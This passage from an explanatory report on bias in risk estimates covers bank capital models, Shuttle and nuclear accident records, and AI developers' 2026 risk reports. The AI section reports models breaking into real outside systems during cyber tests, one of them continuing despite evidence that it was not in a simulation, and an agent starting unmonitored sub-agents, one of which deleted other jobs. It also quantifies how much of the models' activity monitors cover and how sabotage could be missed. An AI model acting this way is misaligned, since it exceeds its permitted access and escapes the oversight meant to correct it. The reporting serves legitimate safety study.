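This adjusts for bias using the bank's own errors instead of a reference class, and it leaves less room for negotiation than the British uplifts did. Under the 1996 rule, a bank with five to nine exceptions could avoid the increase only by showing that its model was sound. With ten or more, the increase was automatic except in extraordinary circumstances. Under the current rule, a day when the bank can't produce its figures counts as an exception, so it can't avoid the test by losing data.

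Even with 250 results a year, the test often gives the wrong answer. It penalises an accurate model in about 11% of years, and in 44% of years it fails to penalise a model whose losses exceed the estimate twice as often as they should.

The penalties are also too small to deter a bank that understates its risk on purpose. Suppose the true value-at-risk is 100 and the bank reports 88, which losses would exceed on about 2% of days. Using the committee's probabilities and assuming regulators apply every penalty, the bank would hold about 292 in capital on average. An honest bank would hold about 305, which includes occasional penalties due to bad luck. Understating its risk would therefore reduce the capital the bank holds, unless regulators responded in other ways, such as withdrawing permission to use the model.

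The test compares the estimates with losses over one day, although the capital requirement is based on losses over ten. The Basel Committee thought a ten-day comparison would mean little because banks change their holdings so much in that time. Regulators therefore check the estimates against mild, frequent losses rather than the rare, severe ones the capital is meant to absorb.

Banks could also weaken the test through their choice of data. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson found that many American and international banks had tested their models against profits that included fees and commissions. Steady fee income can hide a trading loss that would otherwise count as an exception. The current rule excludes fees and commissions.

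### Under-reporting when capital is short

Banks have the strongest incentive to under-report risk when they are short of capital, because raising more is most expensive then and any penalty for under-reporting comes later. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks respond to this incentive, using quarterly figures from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions (days when losses exceeded its own risk estimate) in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter.

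A riskier portfolio wouldn't explain this, because an accurate value-at-risk rises with the risk, and the bank's losses still exceed it on 1 day in 100. Begley and colleagues also controlled for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that affected all banks. But a bank's model might have become less accurate at the same time as its capital fell.

To address this, they compared banks on either side of the threshold of five exceptions. The fifth exception brings extra scrutiny, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank that already has five has less to lose. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to differ that sharply between the two groups, so this is good evidence that incentives mattered. However, most of the exceptions came from the financial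 crisis, so the study covers many banks and quarters but only one major episode.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from accurate models | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The banks' estimates were too high in calm years and much too low in the crisis, when accuracy mattered most. These errors nearly cancel out over the whole period, which makes the estimates look nearly perfect.

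*Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) also found overstatement. Over 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks, accurate models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but there were only two. Pérignon and colleagues calculated that the banks had overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%. They attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to banks adding up the risks of different businesses without allowing enough for the chance that gains in one would offset losses in another. The two studies are compatible, since a bank can be cautious while it has plenty of capital and under-report when it runs short. But the Basel rule corrects only estimates that are too low, and a regulator that applied an upward adjustment to every bank would have made the Canadian estimates less accurate.

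### German banks' default estimates

From 2007, the Basel II rules also let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against loans. The key input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual German loans to show that banks systematically under-reported this risk, especially where they gained most from doing so.

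The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as regulators approved each model. During the transition, each bank estimated default probabilities for two groups of loans, but only one group's estimates affected the bank's capital. Behn and colleagues compared the groups at 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
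| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |

When two banks had lent to the same company in the same year, default estimates that affected a bank's required capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that didn't. Replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower risk estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The recession doesn't explain the gap, because it affected both groups. A shortage of good models doesn't explain it either, because regulators approved the best ones first.

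Behn and colleagues found that the underestimation was worst for loans that banks made after the reform, while estimates for existing loans didn't fall with the move to the new system. This suggests that the rules affected how banks built and used their models for new business. The researchers don't accuse the banks of fraud, and an auditor looking for altered figures might have found nothing.

### Why regulators added a floor

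The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledged that banks had an incentive to minimise their risk figures when those figures determined how much capital they had to hold. Studies had also found that banks' figures differed by more than the riskiness of their assets could explain. The committee therefore limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models.

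Regulators publish standard risk weights for banks that don't use their own models. A bank that uses models must now calculate its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital it must hold, with both its models and the standard weights. The total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

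Regulators can apply the floor without measuring how biased a model is, but the floor doesn't correct the bias. This bank could still report €72.5 billion if the right figure were €90 billion. If the right figure were €60 billion, the floor would make the bank hold too much capital even if it had reported honestly.

The committee also concluded that banks can't reliably model some assets, including those that rarely default. It stopped banks from using their own models for shareholdings and for operational risk, which covers losses from failed systems, misconduct and outside events. Banks could still estimate the chance that a large company or financial institution would default on a loan, but no longer how much they would lose if it did.

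More recent estimates for loans to smaller companies were too high on average. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared EU banks' default estimates with actual defaults, using data collected between 2017 and 2024. The average estimate was about 1.5 times the default rate. Raising these estimates based on the German experience of 2008–2012 would have made them less accurate.

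Banks varied widely around the average, and one bank's caution doesn't protect another's creditors. The least cautious tenth of banks estimated about half the actual default rate or less. Casellina and colleagues found that banks had set their estimates too low for 16.7% of lending by value if defaults are independent, but for only about 3% on more realistic assumptions. Companies tend to default together in a bad year, so a single recession can make a sound model look wrong.

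Governments have been slow to adopt the floor. The UK plans to introduce most of the package in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that American regulators proposed in March to leave out the floor for banks' trading businesses. The proposal would also end the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk, so no floor would be needed for those risks, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rules on 1 December 2026.

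### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

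A safety officer at the launch site had already taken the outside view by looking at earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman suggested a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature designs and thought special care might reduce this to 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Edinburgh's tram company had similarly argued that its project wasn't comparable to the others.

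The Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters per flight, and a leaking seal in one of them destroyed *Challenger*. Over the whole programme, one booster in 270 failed catastrophically. The estimate of 1 in 100 from past rockets was within about a factor of three of that rate, though a single failure is too little evidence to show which estimate was closer to the true risk.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate had been right.

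Before 1986, the flight record could not show whether the managers' or the engineers' estimate was more accurate, because the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was nearly 100% on the managers' estimate and 79% on the engineers'. The first loss was strong evidence for the engineers' estimate, which implied a 22% chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 25 flights, compared with 1 in 4,000 on the managers' estimate.

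NASA analysts later recalculated the risk of past flights to account for Shuttle weaknesses discovered since, and got roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end. On these figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, and the chance of 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was only about 8%.

The recalculation also comes from a model, so it too could be wrong. But it shows why the average of two losses in 135 flights is a poor basis for an adjustment. NASA kept changing the Shuttle, so the average combines a very dangerous early vehicle with a less dangerous later one.

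### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core will overheat and be seriously damaged. They list the sequences of failures that could cause this, estimate the probability of each failure, and combine the probabilities. The first large study of this kind, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

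The world's power reactors have since operated for more than 20,000 years combined. If the 1975 figure applied to all of them, there should have been about one core melt. The actual number depends on which events one counts.

| What counts | Number | Frequency per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
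| The same, plus Chernobyl | 3 accidents | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| The same, counting each melted core at Fukushima | 5 reactors | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The three accidents, plus four smaller ones | 7 accidents | 1 in 2,900 | 0.01% |

Those who leave out Chernobyl point to its unusual Soviet design, which allowed power surges and lacked the strong containment building of most Western reactors. The 1975 study also covered only American reactors. But every accident has some unusual feature, and an analyst who excludes each one for that reason will always get a low accident frequency.

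At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. The 0.4% in the table is based on counting them as three independent events, which exaggerates the evidence against the estimate. But counting them as one event can hide a different error, because analysts usually calculated the risk for each reactor separately and gave little weight to events that could disable several at once.

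Some fuel melted in each of the four smaller accidents, which happened at Fermi 1 in Michigan, at Lucens in Switzerland, and twice at Saint-Laurent in France. Fermi 1 and Lucens were early or experimental reactors, so their accidents may have little relevance to modern plants. But leaving them out removes part of the industry's experience with new designs.

Researchers have made different choices about which nuclear accidents to count and how to weight them. In *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (2012), Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence counted Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors but not Three Mile Island. That made four meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, or roughly one per 3,600 reactor-years, which they rounded to one per 5,000. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) gave more weight to recent events and found that Fukushima raised the estimated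 risk of a meltdown somewhere in the following year tenfold.

Raju (2016), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's calculations with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. This conclusion is easiest to accept for the lowest estimates. Some manufacturers have calculated meltdown frequencies below 1 in a million a year for new designs, and if that had been true of every reactor so far, even one meltdown would have been unlikely. The new designs haven't operated for long enough to test the possible defence that they are safer than old ones. The record is much weaker evidence against the 1975 figure, and whether it contradicts that figure depends on which row of the table one accepts.

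### How often the scored event happened

To set an adjustment, a regulator has to check enough estimates against outcomes to see how large the error was. In 2008, German banks had more than 51,000 loans whose risk estimates affected how much capital the banks had to hold, and over 1,000 of the borrowers defaulted within a year. With this many loans and defaults, a regulator can measure a bias of 20% or 30%, although it needs several years of data because defaults cluster in recessions.

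If a bank's trading model is accurate, losses exceed its estimate two or three times a year. One year of results is nearly always enough to identify a bank whose losses exceed its estimate five times as often as they should, but often not enough to identify one whose losses exceed it twice as often as they should.

Two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights over thirty years. Allowing for chance, that record is consistent with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight. The managers' estimate was therefore too low by a factor of at least 100, but we can't tell from the same record whether the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too low or too high. For nuclear power, three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are consistent with a frequency between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300. On this record alone, the right adjustment to the 1975 estimate could be anything from a small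 reduction to a ninefold increase, though methods for such rare events can combine the record with other evidence.

Checking estimates of a more frequent event provides more data, but this only helps if the errors in those estimates resemble the errors in estimates of the rare event. Banks' daily results from 2002 to 2006 suggested that their risk models were too cautious, but the next three years showed that the models were not cautious enough.

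## What risks do AI developers estimate, and how have the estimates held up?

Most of the public record on AI developers' risk estimates comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company has published regular assessments of catastrophic risk since February 2026, and some corrections to them. Other large developers mainly publish judgements about what their models can do, which is only part of a risk estimate.

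### What the frameworks ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and research automated so fast that it upsets the balance of power. Staff assess the residual risk for each danger and must also explain why the benefits justify the risks overall.

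Anthropic's policy sets numerical thresholds for some AI abilities but not for risk. For example, Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or if they help to double the pace of AI progress. The policy doesn't define "low" risk numerically, so a reader can't tell whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

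Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, see the report afterward. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. In Norway, by contrast, the consultants who check a project's cost work for the finance ministry, not the agency that wants to build it.

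Each risk report must also review the previous one. Anthropic has to describe changes in its safeguards and goals it missed, and say whether certain decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to check whether its earlier risk ratings were right.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly assess their models' abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff judge whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks, or in improving AI itself. An internal safety group recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels", and if a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. Two models at the same level can pose very different risks if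 one has much better safeguards.

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most developers had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. Without a limit to compare it with, a more accurate risk estimate might not change any decision.

### What the law requires

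The European Union requires more than American states do. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or in words, and decide in advance what level is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, which should take into account, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

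That comes close to requiring a bias adjustment, but a signatory could widen its margin without working out how wrong its earlier assessments were.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also summarize for the state the risks from using their own models internally. The law doesn't require them to give a probability. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it covers strategic misrepresentation but not honest optimism. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows the California law.

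Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than California law does, to mean harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses the legal definition in a separate document. The same risk can therefore be "very low" under Anthropic's policy and higher under the statute.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk of sabotage by its models and of help with known weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk of help with new weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The August edition covers the period up to 15 July. Its longest analysis concerns misalignment, roughly meaning that a model acts in ways its developer would reject if the developer fully understood them. A misaligned model working inside an AI company or a government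 could, for instance, falsify safety research or plant flaws in later models.

Anthropic divides this risk into parts. The model might be misaligned in ways the company already knows about. It might be misaligned across a wide range of situations without anyone having noticed. Or it might misbehave only in particular circumstances that tests are likely to miss. For each of these, the risk is:

risk = probability × harm if it happens × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

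The three results add up to the total for naturally arising misalignment. The table shows the ratings, based on the claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it happens | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and widespread | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular circumstances | Rated together with harm: low | Rated together with probability: low | Low |

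The formula is sound, but it requires numbers, and the ratings are words. "Very low" in the second row could mean a probability of 1% or 0.1%. If "somewhat low" means that safeguards fail to prevent 40% of the harm, the chance of unprevented harm is 0.4% under the first reading and 0.04% under the second.

Splitting a risk into factors also compounds any bias in their estimates. If each of the three factors is estimated at half its true value, their product is an eighth of the true risk.

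The errors are likely to occur together, because several ratings depend on the same claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. If that claim is wrong, tests that found no widespread misalignment are weaker evidence than they seemed, and monitoring will prevent less of the harm, so the estimates of the probability and the unprevented share would both be too low. Nuclear analysts made a comparable mistake when they calculated the risk for each reactor separately. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about hiding did.

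The last two parts of the total are Anthropic's judgments that its list of eight ways a model could cause such a catastrophe is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Mowshowitz finds the first judgment unconvincing because ruling out eight dangers you thought of is little evidence against the ones you didn't. He also points out that the total risk can't be "very low" if engineered misalignment alone is a "low" risk, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

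Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that it had raised the rating because of increased uncertainty.

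This is a bias adjustment of a sort. Anthropic saw signs that analyses like its own might be too favourable, so it raised its risk estimate. But it didn't publish a record of past errors from which it had calculated the size of the increase. It moved the estimate up one band because the next band was "low", and nobody outside the company can tell whether that multiplied the estimate by two or by a hundred. The adjustment resembles the "slippage factor" that Kahneman and Tversky warned about. The Next Web reports that senior staff argued both for and against the increase.

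Anthropic's use of the bands had also shifted. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for earlier models, so the estimated risk had risen within the same band. When the company released Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, it wrote that alignment risk "remains" low, but the August report presented "low" as an increase from "very low". Anthropic may have worded the earlier document loosely, though a numerical estimate would have made the inconsistency obvious.

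Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly despite the higher risk rating. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

### Outside reviews

The main outside reviewer has been METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February 2026, and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

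A few weeks without an incident provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, for the same reason that 24 safe Shuttle flights did. A lack of reported incidents can also mislead, because some incidents go unnoticed. In January 2026 an early version of the same model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the model had not yet been released when this happened. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the incident, which bore directly on the model's behaviour.

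METR was more critical of the February rating for automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk was very low. METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the rating. The survey was an inside view, and the respondents were judging their own employer's model.

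By August Anthropic had a harder test, which asks models to find the causes of problems that its researchers had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. According to Mowshowitz, the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. This estimate is easier to check later than a survey, because anyone with access to the results can see whether a model reaches 85% and what it can do then. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

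The terms of a review affect how much weight it deserves. Anthropic's policy describes a full external review in which reviewers see almost everything and can publish anything except confidential information. The company must commission one only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one, but The Next Web reports that it hadn't done so for the August report.

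METR did review the August report's section on misalignment, under weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Their review appeared in October, about two months after the report, so it couldn't have influenced the rating.

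Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft, which took 24 minutes, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model wrote that it was a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. The Next Web summarises its three criticisms. First, one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported. Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some tests had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but, for lack of time, published the report without addressing the first two in more detail.

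These criticisms are specific and useful, and an outsider without access to the messages couldn't have made them. But the review can't provide independent reassurance, because Mythos 5's favourable verdict would be worthless if the model were misaligned in the way the report describes as unlikely.

### Safeguards that were switched off

The clearest correction concerns biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers, which are programs that block a model's answers when they could help someone build such a weapon. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web, quoting the August report, says this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received the warnings that would have revealed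 the problem. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of those firms couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated people the safeguards were meant to stop.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another of its models search every message the contractors had sent.

| Result of the search | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
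| From deliberate testing of the safeguards | 378 |
| Left to explain | 62 |

Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it has raised its rating for this danger from "very low" to "low", because its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about.

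Anthropic changed the February rating after learning that a safeguard it had counted on was missing in one place. No event had proved the rating wrong, since nobody is known to have built a weapon. NASA's analysts similarly recalculated the risk of early Shuttle flights using weaknesses they discovered later. Such a revision is still an estimate, but it rests on a fact that people can check, in Anthropic's case whether the classifiers were running.

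The same report describes other gaps. Contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Separately, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on sensitive computers, and the agent started further agents that no monitor was watching. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company found out because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

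These gaps matter for the last factor in the misalignment formula, the share of harm that safeguards don't prevent. Anthropic argues that a model attempting sabotage would probably have to act many times, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. The chance of catching one depends on how much the monitors read. According to the blog post, Anthropic's most thorough monitor covers 25% of potentially important actions in its most common coding tools, and 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tool use. If a model makes ten attempts and the monitor samples at random, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one in the first setting and a 2% chance in the second.

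The true chances differ from these. A simpler monitor raises them by reading all of the models' extended reasoning in the most common tools, but a monitor can read an attempt without recognising it. Mowshowitz reports that in Anthropic's tests, a second filtering stage that removes false alarms also discarded most of the genuine cases in two categories. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

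### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned. In one case the model kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't, and it still went ahead when researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer. The company stressed that the models tried only to complete the exercise.

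Anthropic's first count of these incidents was too low. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these were the only ones. In August, staff preparing material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe.

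A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the most influence on the August rating, according to the security blog post. The institute removed the normal safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge (about 8%), a model took potentially harmful action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic hadn't yet seen the transcripts when it published its report.

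None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and a "very low" estimate of the chance of one could still have been correct. But the incidents count against two assumptions behind that rating: that the barriers around a test would hold, and that the company would notice if they didn't. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic discovered its incidents through a review it began after problems at OpenAI, not through routine monitoring.

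### Underestimated abilities

A risk estimate will be too low if it understates what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). Such omissions make a model look less capable than it is, but Anthropic thought the effect was unlikely to be large.

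Forecasts of AI abilities can be compared with results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6% and the forecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

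A later study by the institute shows how such an error affects a risk estimate. The typical biosecurity expert put the annual chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but tests showed that a model had already done so by April 2025. On the experts' own figures, their estimate of the current risk may have been too low by up to a factor of five.

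These forecasters had no product to release, so their mistakes were presumably honest, like those of the Waterloo students. But the examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single misjudgement about the general pace of AI progress would have made all of these forecasts wrong. AI improved faster than most people expected over these years, and if progress slowed, a correction based on these errors would be too large.

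Estimates are also harder to compare over time when the threshold changes. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold used to be whether a model could "significantly help" people to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Since May 2026 it has been whether a model could replace the scarce experts such work requires. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in its August report that its models may give significant help to the relevant people, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the danger more closely, and that may be right, since a little help may not matter much to people who still lack the essential expertise. But the change has the same effect as Edinburgh's tram company moving its project into a class with a lower uplift, because a model now counts as further from the threshold though it is no safer.

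### Precautions taken early

Developers have also acted before they were sure a danger was real. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without confirming that the model was capable enough to need them. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but found this increasingly hard to rule out and published the sabotage report required for models that cross it. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5 from general release, because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, until it had a version with stronger safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities.

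These decisions suggest that developers don't always choose the reading that lets them release soonest, since several of them lost the company time or sales. But they are evidence of how cautiously developers act on an estimate, not of whether the estimate is accurate. A firm can add a generous margin to a figure that is still too low. The first example also shows how a cautious decision can fail in practice, because the safeguards Anthropic adopted early, in May 2025, included the classifiers that weren't running on its contractor platforms.

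If a developer took a precaution and later established that the model had been well below the threshold, that would be evidence that the developer had overestimated the risk. To establish this, someone would have to test an old model whose danger no longer matters commercially.

### Which way the errors point

Nearly all the documented errors made risks seem lower than they were. Safeguards covered less than Anthropic assumed, the first count of incidents was too low, early tests understated what models could do, and forecasters expected important abilities to arrive later than they did.

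Some of that pattern comes from how people find errors. A missing safeguard eventually leads to a tip, a deleted job or a break-in, which somebody investigates. Nothing prompts an investigation when a safeguard works better than expected, so a risk estimate that was too high is likely to go unnoticed. The banks in the Canadian study had overstated their risk for years, and researchers could see this only because the banks had recorded a prediction for every trading day, including the thousands on which nothing went wrong.

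The record is also uneven because it depends on what each developer discloses. The Next Web found that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. Anthropic's errors are known largely because it looked for and reported them, and a developer that published nothing would appear to have made none. Ranking companies by their known errors would therefore penalise the most open one.

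The evidence gives reason to suspect that assumptions about safeguards and abilities tend to be too favourable, but it is too limited to show by how much. To work that out, a regulator would need to know how many such assumptions Anthropic had made and how many had held. Five failures among ten assumptions would call for a large correction, and five among five hundred for a small one, but the company has published its failures without listing everything it checked. The record also doesn't show whether the final estimates, of the chance of a catastrophe, are too high or too low.

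## How could a bias adjustment be calculated without a record of catastrophes?

A developer that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 a year will probably never find out whether it was right. But that estimate depends on smaller claims, such as how often a monitor catches sabotage, and people can check many of those within months. The errors they find could be a basis for a bias adjustment. An adjustment could also draw on experts' results on questions with known answers, on incidents that stopped short of a catastrophe, or on how often careful safety arguments turn out to be wrong.

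### Scoring the smaller claims

A scorable claim is a dated prediction, with a probability, that someone can later mark true or false. For example, a developer might be 95% sure that none of its models will pass a particular virology test before July, that its classifiers will block at least 99% of a hired attacker's requests, or that its monitors will catch at least 90% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. If the developer is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the claims it makes with 95% confidence will turn out false.

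Suppose it makes 40 such claims and 6 fail. The simplest correction replaces the stated failure rate with the observed one:

corrected failure rate = claims that failed ÷ claims made at that level of confidence

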